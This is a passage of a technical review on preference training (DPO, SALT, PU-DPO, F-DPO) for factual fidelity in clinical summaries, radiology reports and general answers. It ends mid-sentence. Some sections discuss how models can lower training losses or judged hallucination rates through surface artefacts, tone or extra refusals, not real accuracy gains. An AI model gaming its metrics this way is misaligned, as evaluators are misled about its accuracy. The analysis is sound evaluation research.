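Mishra and colleagues point out that an omission plus an addition can make any change, such as turning a high fever into a mild one. The forward prompt, however, restricts additions to true material from the note, so neither operation requires a false statement, even though the result is labeled a "hallucinated" summary. A model trained on these pairs therefore learns little about wrong doses or invented allergies. It mostly learns what a summary should include, which is the part of factual fidelity that checkers for news summaries tend to miss.

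In one published example, a patient bled heavily while taking blood thinners. The clinician's first line lists symptoms that require immediate help. GPT-4 removed "shortness of breath" and "palpitations" from the list. It also inserted three diagnoses from the note, including "HIT", an abbreviation for a dangerous reaction to the drug heparin. A doctor judged all three additions harmless but both omissions harmful, because the patient might ignore the omitted symptoms.

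GPT-3.5 wrote nine edit instructions for the same summary. Two removed symptoms, two inserted the word "and", and five inserted "Please". The edited summary contains the phrase "Please You will need an INR checked" (INR is a measure of blood clotting). A preference model could learn from such pairs that text containing "Please" is worse.

*Synthetic Imitation Edit Feedback for Factual Alignment in Clinical Summarization* (Mishra, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier version of the method, which introduced other differences between the chosen and rejected texts. In one example, ChatGPT put the sentence "Pt was admitted after catherization after IV hydration" at the top of a patient's instructions. The sentence is true, but it uses clinical shorthand that is wrong for the reader and would rarely appear in the chosen texts. In another example, all four ADD instructions were for sentences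 that the summary already contained. Only the omissions had any effect, so the rejected text was simply the shorter one.

### How often the edits do what they should

One doctor and two medical students checked ten summaries from each pipeline. They judged whether each instruction damaged the summary in the forward direction or improved it in the reverse direction, as intended, and whether they preferred the edited summary to the original.

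| Direction and editor | Instructions that worked | ADD that worked | OMIT that worked | Edited version preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward, GPT-4 | 54% | 35% | 72% | 7% |
| Forward, GPT-3.5 | 33% | 19% | 71% | 7% |
| Reverse, GPT-4 | 43% | 52% | 12% | 27% |
| Reverse, GPT-3.5 | 29% | 47% | 8% | 33% |

The whole-summary labels look sound in the forward direction, where annotators preferred the damaged version in only 2 of 30 judgements, since one harmful omission is enough to make a summary worse. But nearly half of GPT-4's individual edits did no damage, and each pair's label applies to all the edits in it. For example, a model trained on the bleeding patient's summary gets the same kind of signal from the missing "palpitations" as from the added "HIT".

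The reverse labels are wrong more often than right, since the annotators preferred the small model's draft to GPT-4's correction in 22 of 30 judgements. In the summary for a patient recovering from heart surgery, GPT-4 added the name of the operation, which the doctor found useful. It also deleted the advice to keep creams and lotions off the wounds, which the doctor did not find useful. GPT-3.5 also deleted the warning not to drive for a month. Both GPT models seem much better at identifying missing details than at judging which details can be removed.

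These percentages are rough. Annotator agreement on GPT-4's forward instructions had a kappa of 0.13, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For GPT-3.5's it was 0.73, perhaps because recognizing that "Please" is harmless takes no medical training. Some of the disagreement may be clerical, because in both studies' guidelines the text codes a damaging instruction as 0 but a table codes it as 1. In one example from the 2023 study, which had a mean kappa of 0.38, the two students gave opposite labels to seven of eight instructions, although their comments mostly agreed.

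### When two texts share most of their words

GPT-4 changes less of the text than GPT-3.5 does. Mishra and colleagues compared the clinicians' summaries with each model's damaged versions using ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. The score was 0.84 for GPT-4 and 0.52 for GPT-3.5. A small edit is less likely to introduce artefacts, but it causes a problem for DPO.

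In the DPO loss, shared words cancel only up to the first difference. The two versions of the bleeding patient's summary diverge after "If you develop chest pain", and almost all of the text comes after that point. Both versions later tell the patient to take all medications as listed. DPO raises the probability of that sentence given the clinician's preceding text and lowers it given GPT-4's. The two contexts are so similar that the model represents them in nearly the same way, so the two adjustments work against each other.

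DPO also rewards only the gap between the two texts. In the earlier line about apixaban, the chosen text has "5 mg" and the rejected one has "2.5 mg". Suppose the model gives probability to just three doses at that point, computed from an internal vector for the context. Training shifts this vector in the direction that separates "5" from "2.5". If that direction mostly encodes dose size, the shift favours large doses in general. In this invented example, it raises each dose's log-score in proportion to its distance from 2.5 mg.

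| Dose | Probability before | Added to log-score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 mg (rejected) | 30% | 0 | 8% |
| 5 mg (chosen) | 60% | 1 | 41% |
| 10 mg (in neither text) | 10% | 3 | 51% |

The odds of 5 mg against 2.5 mg have risen from 2 to about 5.4. With $\beta=0.1$, and ignoring the words after the dose, this lowers the DPO loss from 0.693 to 0.644. But the correct dose has become less likely, and the model now gives the highest probability to double the correct dose.

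In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the probability of the chosen texts. The fall is harmless if the probability moves to texts with the same meaning, but they showed that it can also move to texts with the opposite meaning. When they trained a small model, OLMo-1B, to answer "No" rather than "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 and the probability of "Yes" rose. In a larger experiment, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, and for over 70% of the prompts both texts in the pair were refusals. The model's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

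Researchers disagree about which pairs cause this. Pal and colleagues, who proposed a remedy called DPO-Positive in 2024, blamed pairs with a small edit distance, meaning that few changes turn one text into the other. That would put GPT-4's edited summaries among the worst cases. Razin and colleagues tested the idea on general chat data by training on groups of 512 pairs with different degrees of similarity. Edit distance did not predict displacement. A score computed from the model's internal vectors did:

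$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle H^+,H^-\rangle-\lVert H^+\rVert^2.$$

$H^+$ is the sum of the model's internal vectors over the words of the chosen text, and $H^-$ is the same sum for the rejected text. The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is large when two vectors are long and point the same way. Chosen texts lost more probability in groups with higher scores.

The formula gives different predictions for additions and omissions. If the rejected text is the chosen text plus extra words whose vectors sum to $E$, then $H^-\approx H^++E$ and the score is about $\langle H^+,E\rangle$, which is nearly always positive in current models. If the rejected text omits those words instead, the score is nearly always negative. Additions should therefore lower the probability of the clinician's text more than omissions do. Razin and colleagues found that the rejected text is often the longer one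 in high-scoring pairs, but their data contained no clinical edits.

DPO-Positive adds a penalty to the loss whenever the chosen text becomes less probable than it was under the reference model. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) describes it as a way to keep log-likelihoods high on pairs with small edit distances. In the notation used for DPO above, the loss on one pair is

$$-\log\sigma\Big(s_\theta(x,y_w)-s_\theta(x,y_l)-\beta\lambda\max\Big(0,\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}\Big)\Big),$$

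where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the dose example, the log-probability of 5 mg fell by 0.37. With $\lambda=5$, the penalty outweighs the gain in the odds, and the loss rises from 0.693 to 0.737. Training would then avoid the shift towards 10 mg.

Simpler remedies are to add an ordinary likelihood term for the chosen text or to drop the risky pairs. Razin and colleagues found that both prevented the fall in refusals, but keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised the refusal rate more than adding the term did. Discarding pairs has a serious drawback for edited clinical text, because it can remove the edits closest to the original, and that closeness keeps artefacts out. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues for keeping difficult pairs and training on them differently. It also found that DPO with an added likelihood term scored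 only about half as high as plain DPO on general chat data, so protecting the chosen text can reduce quality elsewhere.

Newer work still finds displacement. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) again shows the probabilities of chosen and rejected texts falling together while the gap between them widens. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that similarity between the paired texts is still the main suspected cause, though researchers measure it in different ways. It also notes that DPO tends to do harm in mathematics, where only a few answers are correct. Doses and drug names likewise have hardly any alternatives as good as the right one.

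### Training on the words that changed

SALT, short for sequence alignment (un)likelihood training, avoids much of this difficulty by treating words the edit changed differently from words it left alone. Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj (2023) developed it for real edits in *Improving Summarization with Human Edits*. Their data came from 215 recorded consultations. Software drafted the notes, and clinicians or scribes corrected them, changing about 6% of the text.

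The method first aligns the two texts. In one of their examples, an editor changes "patient takes one aspirin daily" to "patient doesn't want to take aspirin". The words "patient" and "aspirin" match. "Takes", "one" and "daily" occur only in the rejected text, and "doesn't", "want", "to" and "take" only in the chosen one. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SALT}}=-\alpha_1\sum_{t\in A}\log p_t-\alpha_2\sum_{t\in C}\log p_t-\alpha_3\sum_{t\in R}\log(1-p_t).$$

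$A$ contains the matching words, $C$ those found only in the chosen text and $R$ those found only in the rejected text. $p_t$ is the model's probability for word $t$, given the note and the preceding words, and the $\alpha$s are weights. (Mishra and colleagues print the last term with the opposite sign, which would reward the rejected words, but their description fits the version here.)

SALT's loss depends on absolute probabilities, which gives it some protection against displacement. With all weights at 1, the loss in the dose example starts at $-\log 0.60-\log 0.70\approx 0.87$. After the shift towards 10 mg, it rises to $-\log 0.41-\log 0.92\approx 0.97$, whereas the DPO loss fell.

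Yao and colleagues compared the methods on the clinicians' edits, using the smallest version of GPT-2. ROUGE-1, which measures single-word overlap, was 0.394 for SALT, 0.379 for the better of two DPO models and 0.381 for training on the corrected notes alone. SALT also gave the corrected note the higher implicit reward in 59% of test pairs, compared with 48% and 53% for the two DPO models. DPO had thus hardly learned to rank the pairs, although its loss directly trains this ranking. The training set had only 1,279 short examples, and a larger model might have done better.

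Yao and colleagues warn that alignment can locate a clinician's edit but cannot show whether it corrects an error or only reflects the clinician's taste. The same applies to edits by GPT-4. When a rejected summary only omits words, $R$ is empty, and SALT only imitates the clinician, with extra weight on the omitted words. When the summary also adds words, $R$ contains them, but the annotators found about two thirds of GPT-4's additions harmless. The penalty term, which is the only term that discourages anything, therefore acts mostly on harmless details.

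### Fidelity or imitation of clinicians

Mishra and colleagues trained GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and Llama 2 (7 billion) on their edited pairs. They compared the results with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains only on the clinicians' summaries. The table shows the results with GPT-4 as the editor. UMLS-F1 measures the overlap of medical terms with the clinician's summary. G-Eval is GPT-4's rating of factual consistency, from 1 to 10. Two medical students also checked 50 summaries for missing or incorrect information, and the last column gives the share of direct comparisons that the model won against its SFT version.

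| Model and training | ROUGE-L | UMLS-F1 | G-Eval | Wins against SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SFT | 34.5 | 31.8 | 3.96 | – |
| GPT-2, DPO, forward pairs | 37.4 | 34.8 | 4.42 | 78% |
| GPT-2, SALT, forward pairs | 38.6 | 36.5 | 4.60 | 72% |
| GPT-2, DPO, reverse pairs | 34.3 | 33.6 | 4.34 | 72% |
| GPT-2, SALT, reverse pairs | 37.0 | 34.4 | 4.48 | 74% |
| Llama 2, SFT | 38.0 | 35.5 | 6.48 | – |
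| Llama 2, DPO, forward pairs | 40.5 | 36.8 | 6.71 | 60% |
| Llama 2, SALT, forward pairs | 40.5 | 37.5 | 6.82 | 74% |
| Llama 2, DPO, reverse pairs | 34.9 | 33.0 | – | – |
| Llama 2, SALT, reverse pairs | 34.7 | 32.0 | – | – |

The forward pairs improved every score for both models. In the 2023 study, DPO on ChatGPT's edits had already improved on SFT for both models, raising Llama 2's G-Eval score from 6.35 to 6.65. But most of these scores would also rise if a model wrote more like a clinician. ROUGE-L and UMLS-F1 compare the output with the clinician's summary, and the G-Eval prompt includes that summary alongside the note. The students' comparison is the best evidence on fidelity, but it is weak for one of the four forward results, a 60% win rate on 50 summaries. That is about 30 wins, and random choices would produce at least that many about one time in ten.

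SFT provides a partial control for imitation. *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* (2026) includes such a baseline for this purpose, because it teaches a model what the chosen texts are like without any preference pressure. DPO can still push a model further towards clinicians' habits than SFT does, since every rejected text carries traces of GPT's editing. To measure this, researchers would need pairs in which GPT rewrites the clinician's summary without losing a needed detail. SYNFAC-EDIT has no such pairs, and it has no control for length either. (Yamamoto and Kawahara put pairs without a factual difference to use in training by reversing their labels.)

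The reverse pairs serve as an accidental control because their chosen texts come from GPT-4, not from clinicians. With DPO, they did not change GPT-2's ROUGE-L, but they raised its G-Eval score and win rate almost as much as the forward pairs did. The ROUGE-L gain from the forward pairs therefore probably reflects closeness to clinicians' wording, while the gain in judged accuracy does not depend on it. The annotators disagreed with most of the reverse labels, however, so this is not good evidence that GPT-2 learned fidelity. It may have learned something cruder, such as including more material from the note, which would help a weak model that leaves out a lot. The same pairs lowered Llama 2's ROUGE-L to about three points below its SFT score.

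The difference between the two editors is evidence against pure imitation of style. GPT-3.5 altered the summaries more heavily, so the clinicians' style should have been easiest to learn from its pairs. Yet training on them barely changed ROUGE-L scores, with GPT-2 going from 34.5 to 34.7 with DPO and to 34.3 with SALT. Easy clues such as "Please" may have let the models reduce the loss without learning much else. Mishra and colleagues add that heavy rewriting makes the alignment in SALT less accurate. The models learned more from GPT-4's pairs, which had fewer such clues, but it is unclear whether they learned fidelity.

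Training a model to imitate clinicians can reduce fidelity, because their instructions include details missing from the source. The bleeding patient's summary mentions a note excusing her from work, and another summary tells the patient to take a chewable multivitamin, but neither detail appears in the account of the hospital stay. The clinicians knew these details from elsewhere, but a model that learns to write such sentences from the account alone must invent them.

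### Edited reports without a clinician's text as the standard

*Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on a similar task with newer records. Clinicians counted the unsupported and contradicted statements in the summaries without knowing which model had written each one. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produced 29 such statements without training for the task and 57 after SFT on clinicians' instructions. The same training raised its ratings for fluency and coherence.

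In their own method, both texts in each pair are on-policy. The model drafts a summary, a detector flags medical terms that the source does not support, and the model revises its draft. The revision becomes the chosen text and the draft the rejected one. This removes the contrast between clinicians' prose and GPT's, though revision may leave traces of its own. After DPO on these pairs, the count was 15, compared with 36 for OpenAI's GPT-5 without special training. The count fell from 26 to 13 for a smaller Llama model, but only from 15 to 13 for Google's Gemma-3-4B.

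The Llama model's unsupported statements fell from 21 to 7, while its contradictions of the source stayed at 8. Revision with the same detector had cut contradictions to 1, so the training pairs probably contained corrections of that kind, but avoiding unsupported statements seems to have been easier to learn. The counts don't include omissions, so a model could lower them by writing less. However, ratings for relevance rose from 3.2 to 3.9 out of 5, so writing less is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

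*Random Direct Preference Optimization for Radiography Report Generation* (2025) uses randomly chosen reports as the rejected texts. These reports contain no traces of editing, but another patient's report will often differ so much from the correct one that the model doesn't need to learn fine distinctions.

Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation*, have the best design for keeping artefacts out. An editor model, GPT-OSS 120B, corrects a draft from the model in training, then writes two versions of it, one that mentions a particular finding and one that omits it. They discard the pair if either version differs too much in length from the draft. If the patient's report mentions the finding, the version with the finding is chosen; otherwise it is rejected. The same editor writes both versions, and the same kind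 of sentence is right for one X-ray and wrong for another, so when half the patients have the finding, a model cannot predict the label from the text alone.

The remaining problem is that clinicians' reports omit findings. Kobayashi and colleagues had two radiologists re-read X-rays from a public collection and counted a finding as present if either radiologist saw it. The original reports had left out fluid around the lungs in 16 of 142 cases (11%), partial lung collapse in 21 of 55 (38%) and an enlarged heart in 14 of 32 (44%). Radiologists often omit a finding that is irrelevant to the reason for the scan. Plain DPO would treat every omitted finding as absent and train the model to omit it too.

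Their method, PU-DPO, corrects the loss for this. Let $\alpha$ be the true share of patients with the finding. The corrected loss is

$$R=\alpha R_p^{+}-\alpha R_p^{-}+R_X^{-}.$$

$R_p^{+}$ is the average loss for preferring the version with the finding, among patients whose reports mention it. $R_p^{-}$ is the average loss for preferring the omission among the same patients, and $R_X^{-}$ is that average among all patients. Suppose that 50 of 100 patients have fluid around the lungs and the reports mention it for 35. Plain DPO treats the other 65 as healthy and is wrong about 15. PU-DPO sums the loss for preferring the omission across all 100 patients, then subtracts 50 times the average of that loss among the 35 known cases. The result estimates the total loss for the 50 healthy patients without identifying them.

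The estimate is right on average if the 35 known cases resemble the 15 hidden ones. Kobayashi and colleagues first made the known and hidden cases similar by deleting findings at random from up to 30% of positive reports. Plain DPO missed more findings as the deletions increased, while PU-DPO still detected 76% to 77% of findings at the highest deletion rate, without a comparable rise in false alarms. On 500 real X-rays labelled by five radiologists, PU-DPO recovered more of the omitted findings than plain DPO, but the sample was too small to establish a consistent gain. The correction did not improve results for enlarged hearts. A statistical test showed that the hidden cases of that condition differ from the reported ones, which violates the estimate's assumption.

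## Model-written false answers in a general preference set

In the clinical experiments, an annotator could check each summary against the patient's record. F-DPO (factuality-aware direct preference optimization), from Chaduvula and colleagues, uses altered answers to general questions, which usually come with no source to check the answers against. It therefore trains for factuality rather than fidelity to a source, and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, labels which answers are factual.

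### Where the 45,000 pairs come from

Chaduvula and colleagues started from Skywork, a set of about 80,000 preference pairs that Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) assembled from public data in *Skywork-Reward*. Very little of it is expert text. Language models wrote both answers in most pairs, and an existing reward model, not people, assigned about 73% of the preference labels. Half of those machine-labelled pairs are mathematics problems. Another 8% of the set consists of prompts designed to confuse a model about which requests are harmful.

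Skywork also contains an artefact in one subset, according to *RM-R1* (2025), which trained reward models on the same data. The rejected answers there consistently contain a stray marker that opens a chat turn, and the chosen answers do not. *RM-R1* dropped the subset, which makes up about 30% of Skywork. Chaduvula and colleagues describe a cleaning step that removes duplicates, which would leave the marker in place.

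GPT-4o-mini then gave every answer a label $h$, with 0 for factual and 1 for hallucinated. It had no reference text, so it would label a false answer factual if its own knowledge contained the same error. The prompt also calls for a 1 if an answer is vague, incomplete or unverifiable, even if nothing in it is false, so the label measures a mixture of truth and thoroughness.

To get more false answers, Chaduvula and colleagues had a language model add two or three subtle errors to correct answers while keeping the text fluent, confident and plausible. They merged these false answers with the Skywork pairs and selected 45,000 pairs. One answer is factual and the other hallucinated in 20,000 pairs, both are factual in 15,000, and both are hallucinated in 10,000.

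As with SYNFAC-EDIT, there is no control in which the same model rewrites a correct answer without adding errors. This gap matters because false answers written by models are often easy to spot. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) tried to separate true answers from false ones with a classifier that used six surface features, including length, hedging and the number of negations, and never saw the question. On HaluEval QA, a benchmark with model-written false answers, the classifier gave a true answer a better score than a false one 97% of the time. The false answers averaged 11.2 words and the true ones 2.3. On MedHallu, a medical benchmark built in a similar way, it did so 82% of the time, and length explained only part of that result.

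F-DPO's negatives probably differ less in length, since the model rewrites answers that are already long. A developer can also control length directly. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) sampled ten answers to each prompt from a model and kept only preference pairs in which the two answers differed in length by at most about 10%. This does not control for differences in hedging or tone.

### Flipping and the margin

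F-DPO makes two changes to DPO. Let $h_w$ and $h_l$ be the labels of the chosen and rejected answers, and let $\Delta h=h_l-h_w$. If $\Delta h$ is negative, the chosen answer is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, so the method swaps them. It then trains on the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{F-DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w)-s_\theta(x,y_l)-\beta\lambda\,\Delta h\big)\big].$$

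The last term is the factuality margin, and $\lambda$ sets its size. After the swaps, $\Delta h$ is 1 if only the rejected answer is hallucinated and 0 if the labels match. When they match, the margin is zero and the loss is the ordinary DPO loss.

Suppose a rater prefers the polished sentence about Sydney to the bare word "Canberra". Ordinary DPO would make the Sydney answer more likely. GPT-4o-mini labels Sydney 1 and Canberra 0, so $\Delta h=0-1=-1$ and the pair is flipped, which makes Canberra the chosen answer and $\Delta h=1$. Chaduvula and colleagues use $\lambda=100$ for their main results. With that value and $\beta=0.1$, as in the earlier examples, the loss on the flipped pair starts at about 10, compared with 0.69 under DPO.

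The slope of the loss determines how hard each training step pushes the two answers apart. Under DPO, the push starts at half its maximum strength and weakens as the gap between the answers' implicit rewards grows, falling to 18% of the maximum when the gap reaches 1.5. Under F-DPO, the push is still above 99.9% of its maximum at that gap. It falls to half only when the log-odds of the factual answer against the false one have risen by 100, whatever the value of $\beta$.

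Skywork's answers average more than 500 tokens (words or pieces of words), so a shift of about 0.2 per token would add up to a change of 100. A change that size would be enormous if it had to come from two or three facts. If the false version is reworded throughout, small preferences about style could therefore produce it more easily than strong preferences about the facts. This is a reason to worry more about artefacts under F-DPO than under DPO, though training may stop long before the change gets that large.

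### Results for seven models

Chaduvula and colleagues trained seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, from Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma families. GPT-4o-mini scored each answer's factuality from 0 to 10, and answers that scored below 5 counted as hallucinations. The table gives the hallucination rates on held-out prompts from the same data and on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 general instructions.

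| Model | Held-out: base | DPO | F-DPO | AlpacaEval: base | DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% | 0.9% | 1.8% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% | 1.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 2.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% | 11.0% | 15.0% | 9.0% |
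| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% | 2.3% | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% | 4.4% | 6.2% | 4.5% |

Standard DPO raised the held-out rate for five of the seven models. Chaduvula and colleagues attribute this to preference labels that favor fluency and confidence. That is plausible, but a reward model supplied most of Skywork's labels, so the bias would come largely from that model rather than from human raters.

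F-DPO beat standard DPO on all seven models and improved on the base model for six. The seventh, Gemma-2-2B, did worse after F-DPO than before it. The test set appears to have had 500 prompts, judging by the rates. If so, Gemma-2-2B's decline amounts to nine answers and may be due to chance. The advantage over DPO does not depend on a single training run, at least for Llama-3.2-1B, where three runs with different random seeds averaged 29.2% for F-DPO and 41.3% for DPO.

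The largest gain, from 42.4% to 8.4% on Qwen3-8B, is hard to interpret as a gain in truthfulness. Before training, the same judge found hallucinations in only 1.7% of that model's AlpacaEval answers. It also rated 49.2% of the model's held-out answers as inadequate for helpfulness before training and 12.4% after. The held-out answers must have had a broader problem than factual inaccuracy, and training seems to have fixed much of it. Qwen3-8B got slightly worse on AlpacaEval after training.

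Part of the improvement may come from safer answers. In one published example, a prompt asks for a guide to breaking an agency's encryption. The DPO model complies and gets 1 out of 10 for factuality, while the F-DPO model mostly declines and gets 9. GPT-4o-mini's explanation for the low score is that the answer promotes illegal and unethical actions. A model could therefore lower its "hallucination rate" by refusing more harmful requests.

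Using GPT-4o-mini as both labeller and judge makes this worse. If it rates answers as more accurate because they are cautious or have a particular tone, the model learns that bias from the training pairs and scores higher on the test for it. Chaduvula and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini's scores with human ones on a sample and found a correlation of 0.8. This supports the scores in general, but a judge's scores can match human ones on most answers and still have the same bias as the model it helped to train.

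The AlpacaEval test at least uses different prompts, and most of the effect disappears on them. Compared with the base models, F-DPO lowered the hallucination rate for four models and raised it for three, mostly by a point or less. The base models made few errors on these prompts, so there was little room to improve, but the result still doesn't support the claim that F-DPO reduces hallucination in general.

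### Reading the ablations

Chaduvula and colleagues also removed or varied parts of the method. On Qwen2.5-14B, DPO's hallucination rate fell from 8.0% to 3.6% with label flipping alone, to 3.2% with the margin alone, and to 0.8% with both. On Gemma-2-9B, plain DPO with flipped labels did slightly better than the full method (6.4% against 6.8%).

When the margin is used without flipping, $\Delta h$ is −1 in a misordered pair, so the formula adds the margin to the gap instead of subtracting it. With $\beta=0.1$, the loss is then close to zero from the start, and the pair hardly affects training. The margin on its own therefore works partly by reducing the effect of mislabeled pairs, which is a simpler explanation for its success than robustness to noise.

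Raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 100 steadily widened the gap in implicit reward, as expected, since the loss is designed to widen it. Qwen2.5-14B's judged factuality also rose, and was already clearly better than with DPO at $\lambda=20$. Training on half of the data gave the same hallucination rate as training on all of it, 1.2%, while training on a quarter gave 5.0%.

The evidence on whether to keep pairs with two hallucinated answers is mixed. Chaduvula and colleagues recommend keeping them because removing them raised Qwen2.5-14B's hallucination rate from 0.8% to 2.4%. But across the five models they tested, removal raised the rate for three and lowered it for two, and the average factuality score rose for four. A developer with expert text could probably leave such pairs out without losing much.

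### TruthfulQA as an outside check

TruthfulQA is a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. People wrote its true and false reference answers, so those answers contain no traces of F-DPO's error-writing model, and GPT-4o-mini is not used in the scoring. Chaduvula and colleagues tested only Qwen2.5-14B, on 500 questions. BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L measure how far the model's own answers overlap with the true references. The MC scores measure how well the model picks out true answers from a given list. "Factual SFT" is SFT on factually correct answers only.

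| Training | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.106 | 0.315 | 0.500 | 0.357 | 0.500 |
| SFT | 0.142 | 0.363 | 0.371 | 0.286 | 0.371 |
| Standard DPO | 0.105 | 0.318 | 0.472 | 0.362 | 0.472 |
| F-DPO | 0.099 | 0.306 | 0.585 | 0.531 | 0.585 |
| Factual SFT | 0.155 | 0.383 | 0.393 | 0.296 | 0.393 |
| Factual SFT, then DPO | 0.124 | 0.344 | 0.452 | 0.340 | 0.452 |
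| Factual SFT, then F-DPO | 0.102 | 0.318 | 0.561 | 0.515 | 0.561 |

MC1 has one correct answer per question, while MC2 allows several. MC3 is supposed to be a third measure, but its values equal MC1's in every row, so the MC1 and MC3 columns should count as one result.

The rise in MC1 from 0.500 to 0.585 is the best evidence that F-DPO teaches something beyond its own data. Imitating the chosen texts can't explain the gain, because both kinds of SFT lowered the score. Standard DPO also lowered it, so the gain must come from how F-DPO contrasts factual answers with hallucinated ones.

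The contrast could still be partly one of tone. The web page for *Judging by the Cover* reports that 25% of TruthfulQA's true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. Some difference is expected, because "no" is often the right reply to a misconception. Using six surface features, Namjoo and colleagues distinguished true answers from false ones 68.9% of the time on a two-answer version of the benchmark. F-DPO's synthetic negatives are confident by design, and Chaduvula and colleagues describe the trained model as more cautious. A model that had only learned to disfavor confident claims would probably also improve on TruthfulQA.

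Namjoo and colleagues have released a subset of 476 questions on which the surface features do little better than chance. Running F-DPO on it would take little compute and would show how much of the gain remains.

A better-known flaw in TruthfulQA matters less here. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that simple rules, such as picking the odd one out, could in theory score 79.6% on the multiple-choice version with the question hidden. Those rules require seeing all the options together, but the original MC1 computes the probability of each answer separately, as the benchmark's developers explain in *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*. They also found that models scored about the same on the original and on a new version that removes the flaw.

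The bigger limitation is that choosing an answer differs from writing one. DPO trains a model to rank texts, and the multiple-choice scores test ranking. For written answers, Chaduvula and colleagues report only overlap scores, which fell slightly. They attribute the drop to shorter, more careful answers, but overlap scores don't measure whether an answer is true.

### Factuality tuning on unfamiliar questions

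Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Under-Alignment*, tested transfer more directly, although not with F-DPO. They had two Llama models write biographies of famous people, scored each biography by the share of its facts that a knowledge source supported, and built about 2,700 preference pairs per model. Both texts in a pair are on-policy, so the rejected ones contain no traces of editing. They then tested the trained models on new biographies and on three unfamiliar tasks. The table shows the results for DPO, in percent.

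| Test | Llama 2 before | Llama 2 after | Llama 3 before | Llama 3 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New biographies | 82.1 | 87.4 | 86.4 | 91.9 |
| Open-ended explanations | 60.4 | 62.4 | 69.1 | 72.3 |
| Questions with a false premise | 23.0 | 36.2 | 82.9 | 56.0 |
| Short factual questions | 68.1 | 65.1 | 74.3 | 70.2 |

Biographies improved by more than five points for both models, and explanations by two or three. Accuracy on short factual questions fell, as it did under all four of the other training methods that Yuan and colleagues tried. On false-premise questions, the other model improved, but Llama 3, which had been good at detecting them, lost 27 points.

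Yuan and colleagues considered two possible reasons. The models might have changed too little outside biographies, or they might have picked up spurious features and changed in the wrong way. They counted the words where a tuned Llama 2 differed from the original model's first choice. The open-ended explanations had about a third as many of these words as the biographies, so they concluded that the models had changed too little.

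That conclusion doesn't fit the worst result. A model that had barely changed would not lose 27 points, and the word count came from a task on which accuracy rose. Spurious features are still a plausible explanation for the results on false-premise questions, since a model trained only on biographies of real people sees no examples of prompts it should reject.

Adding pairs about single facts on which the model gave contradictory answers recovered some of the loss. Llama 3's average over the four tests had fallen from 78.2 to 72.6 under DPO. With the added pairs, it rose to 76.2, still below its score before DPO. Adding more biography pairs did not help and further lowered accuracy on short questions.

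The most recent test is even less encouraging. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) rebuilt five factuality-tuning methods and applied each to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They did not test F-DPO, but two of the five methods, FLAME and FactAlign, like F-DPO, train on stored preference data. The models wrote their own answers to TruthfulQA questions, and GPT-4o graded them. The base model got 41.6% right, compared with 42.4% for FLAME and 43.5% for FactAlign, and neither gain was statistically significant. Two of the other methods lowered the score to 23.1% and 17.0%.

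FLAME also worked in its original setting but not elsewhere. When Amatya and colleagues rebuilt it in that setting, with a 70-billion-parameter model, they reproduced its published gain in biography accuracy. On the common tests, it did not improve significantly on the base model. They trained each method only once, and often for less time than its inventors had, so longer training might have produced better results.

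They also found that the choice of judge can matter more than the choice of method. When a different model regraded the TruthfulQA answers, up to a third of the labels changed. F-DPO's results on held-out prompts and AlpacaEval all depend on GPT-4o-mini as the judge, so a second judge would be an obvious addition.

Performance outside the training domain also drops in areas other than factuality. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, studied this drop for summaries, helpful answers and safety. Training on automatically labelled examples from the new domain reduced the drop substantially but made the models' outputs much less varied.

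## Translation, paraphrase and change of register

Chaduvula and colleagues altered answers to make them false. But a good translation, paraphrase or change of register preserves the content, so a label marking the result as worse must reflect something other than fidelity.

Most of the evidence comes from translation. Many expert texts already have professional translations, and machine translation software can produce a second translation of each at almost no cost.

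### Professional translators against a machine

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Translation Preference Modeling with RLHF*, built preference pairs without asking anyone for a preference. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the older method with a separate reward model.) They assumed that a high-quality human translation is better than a machine's, and proceeded as follows:

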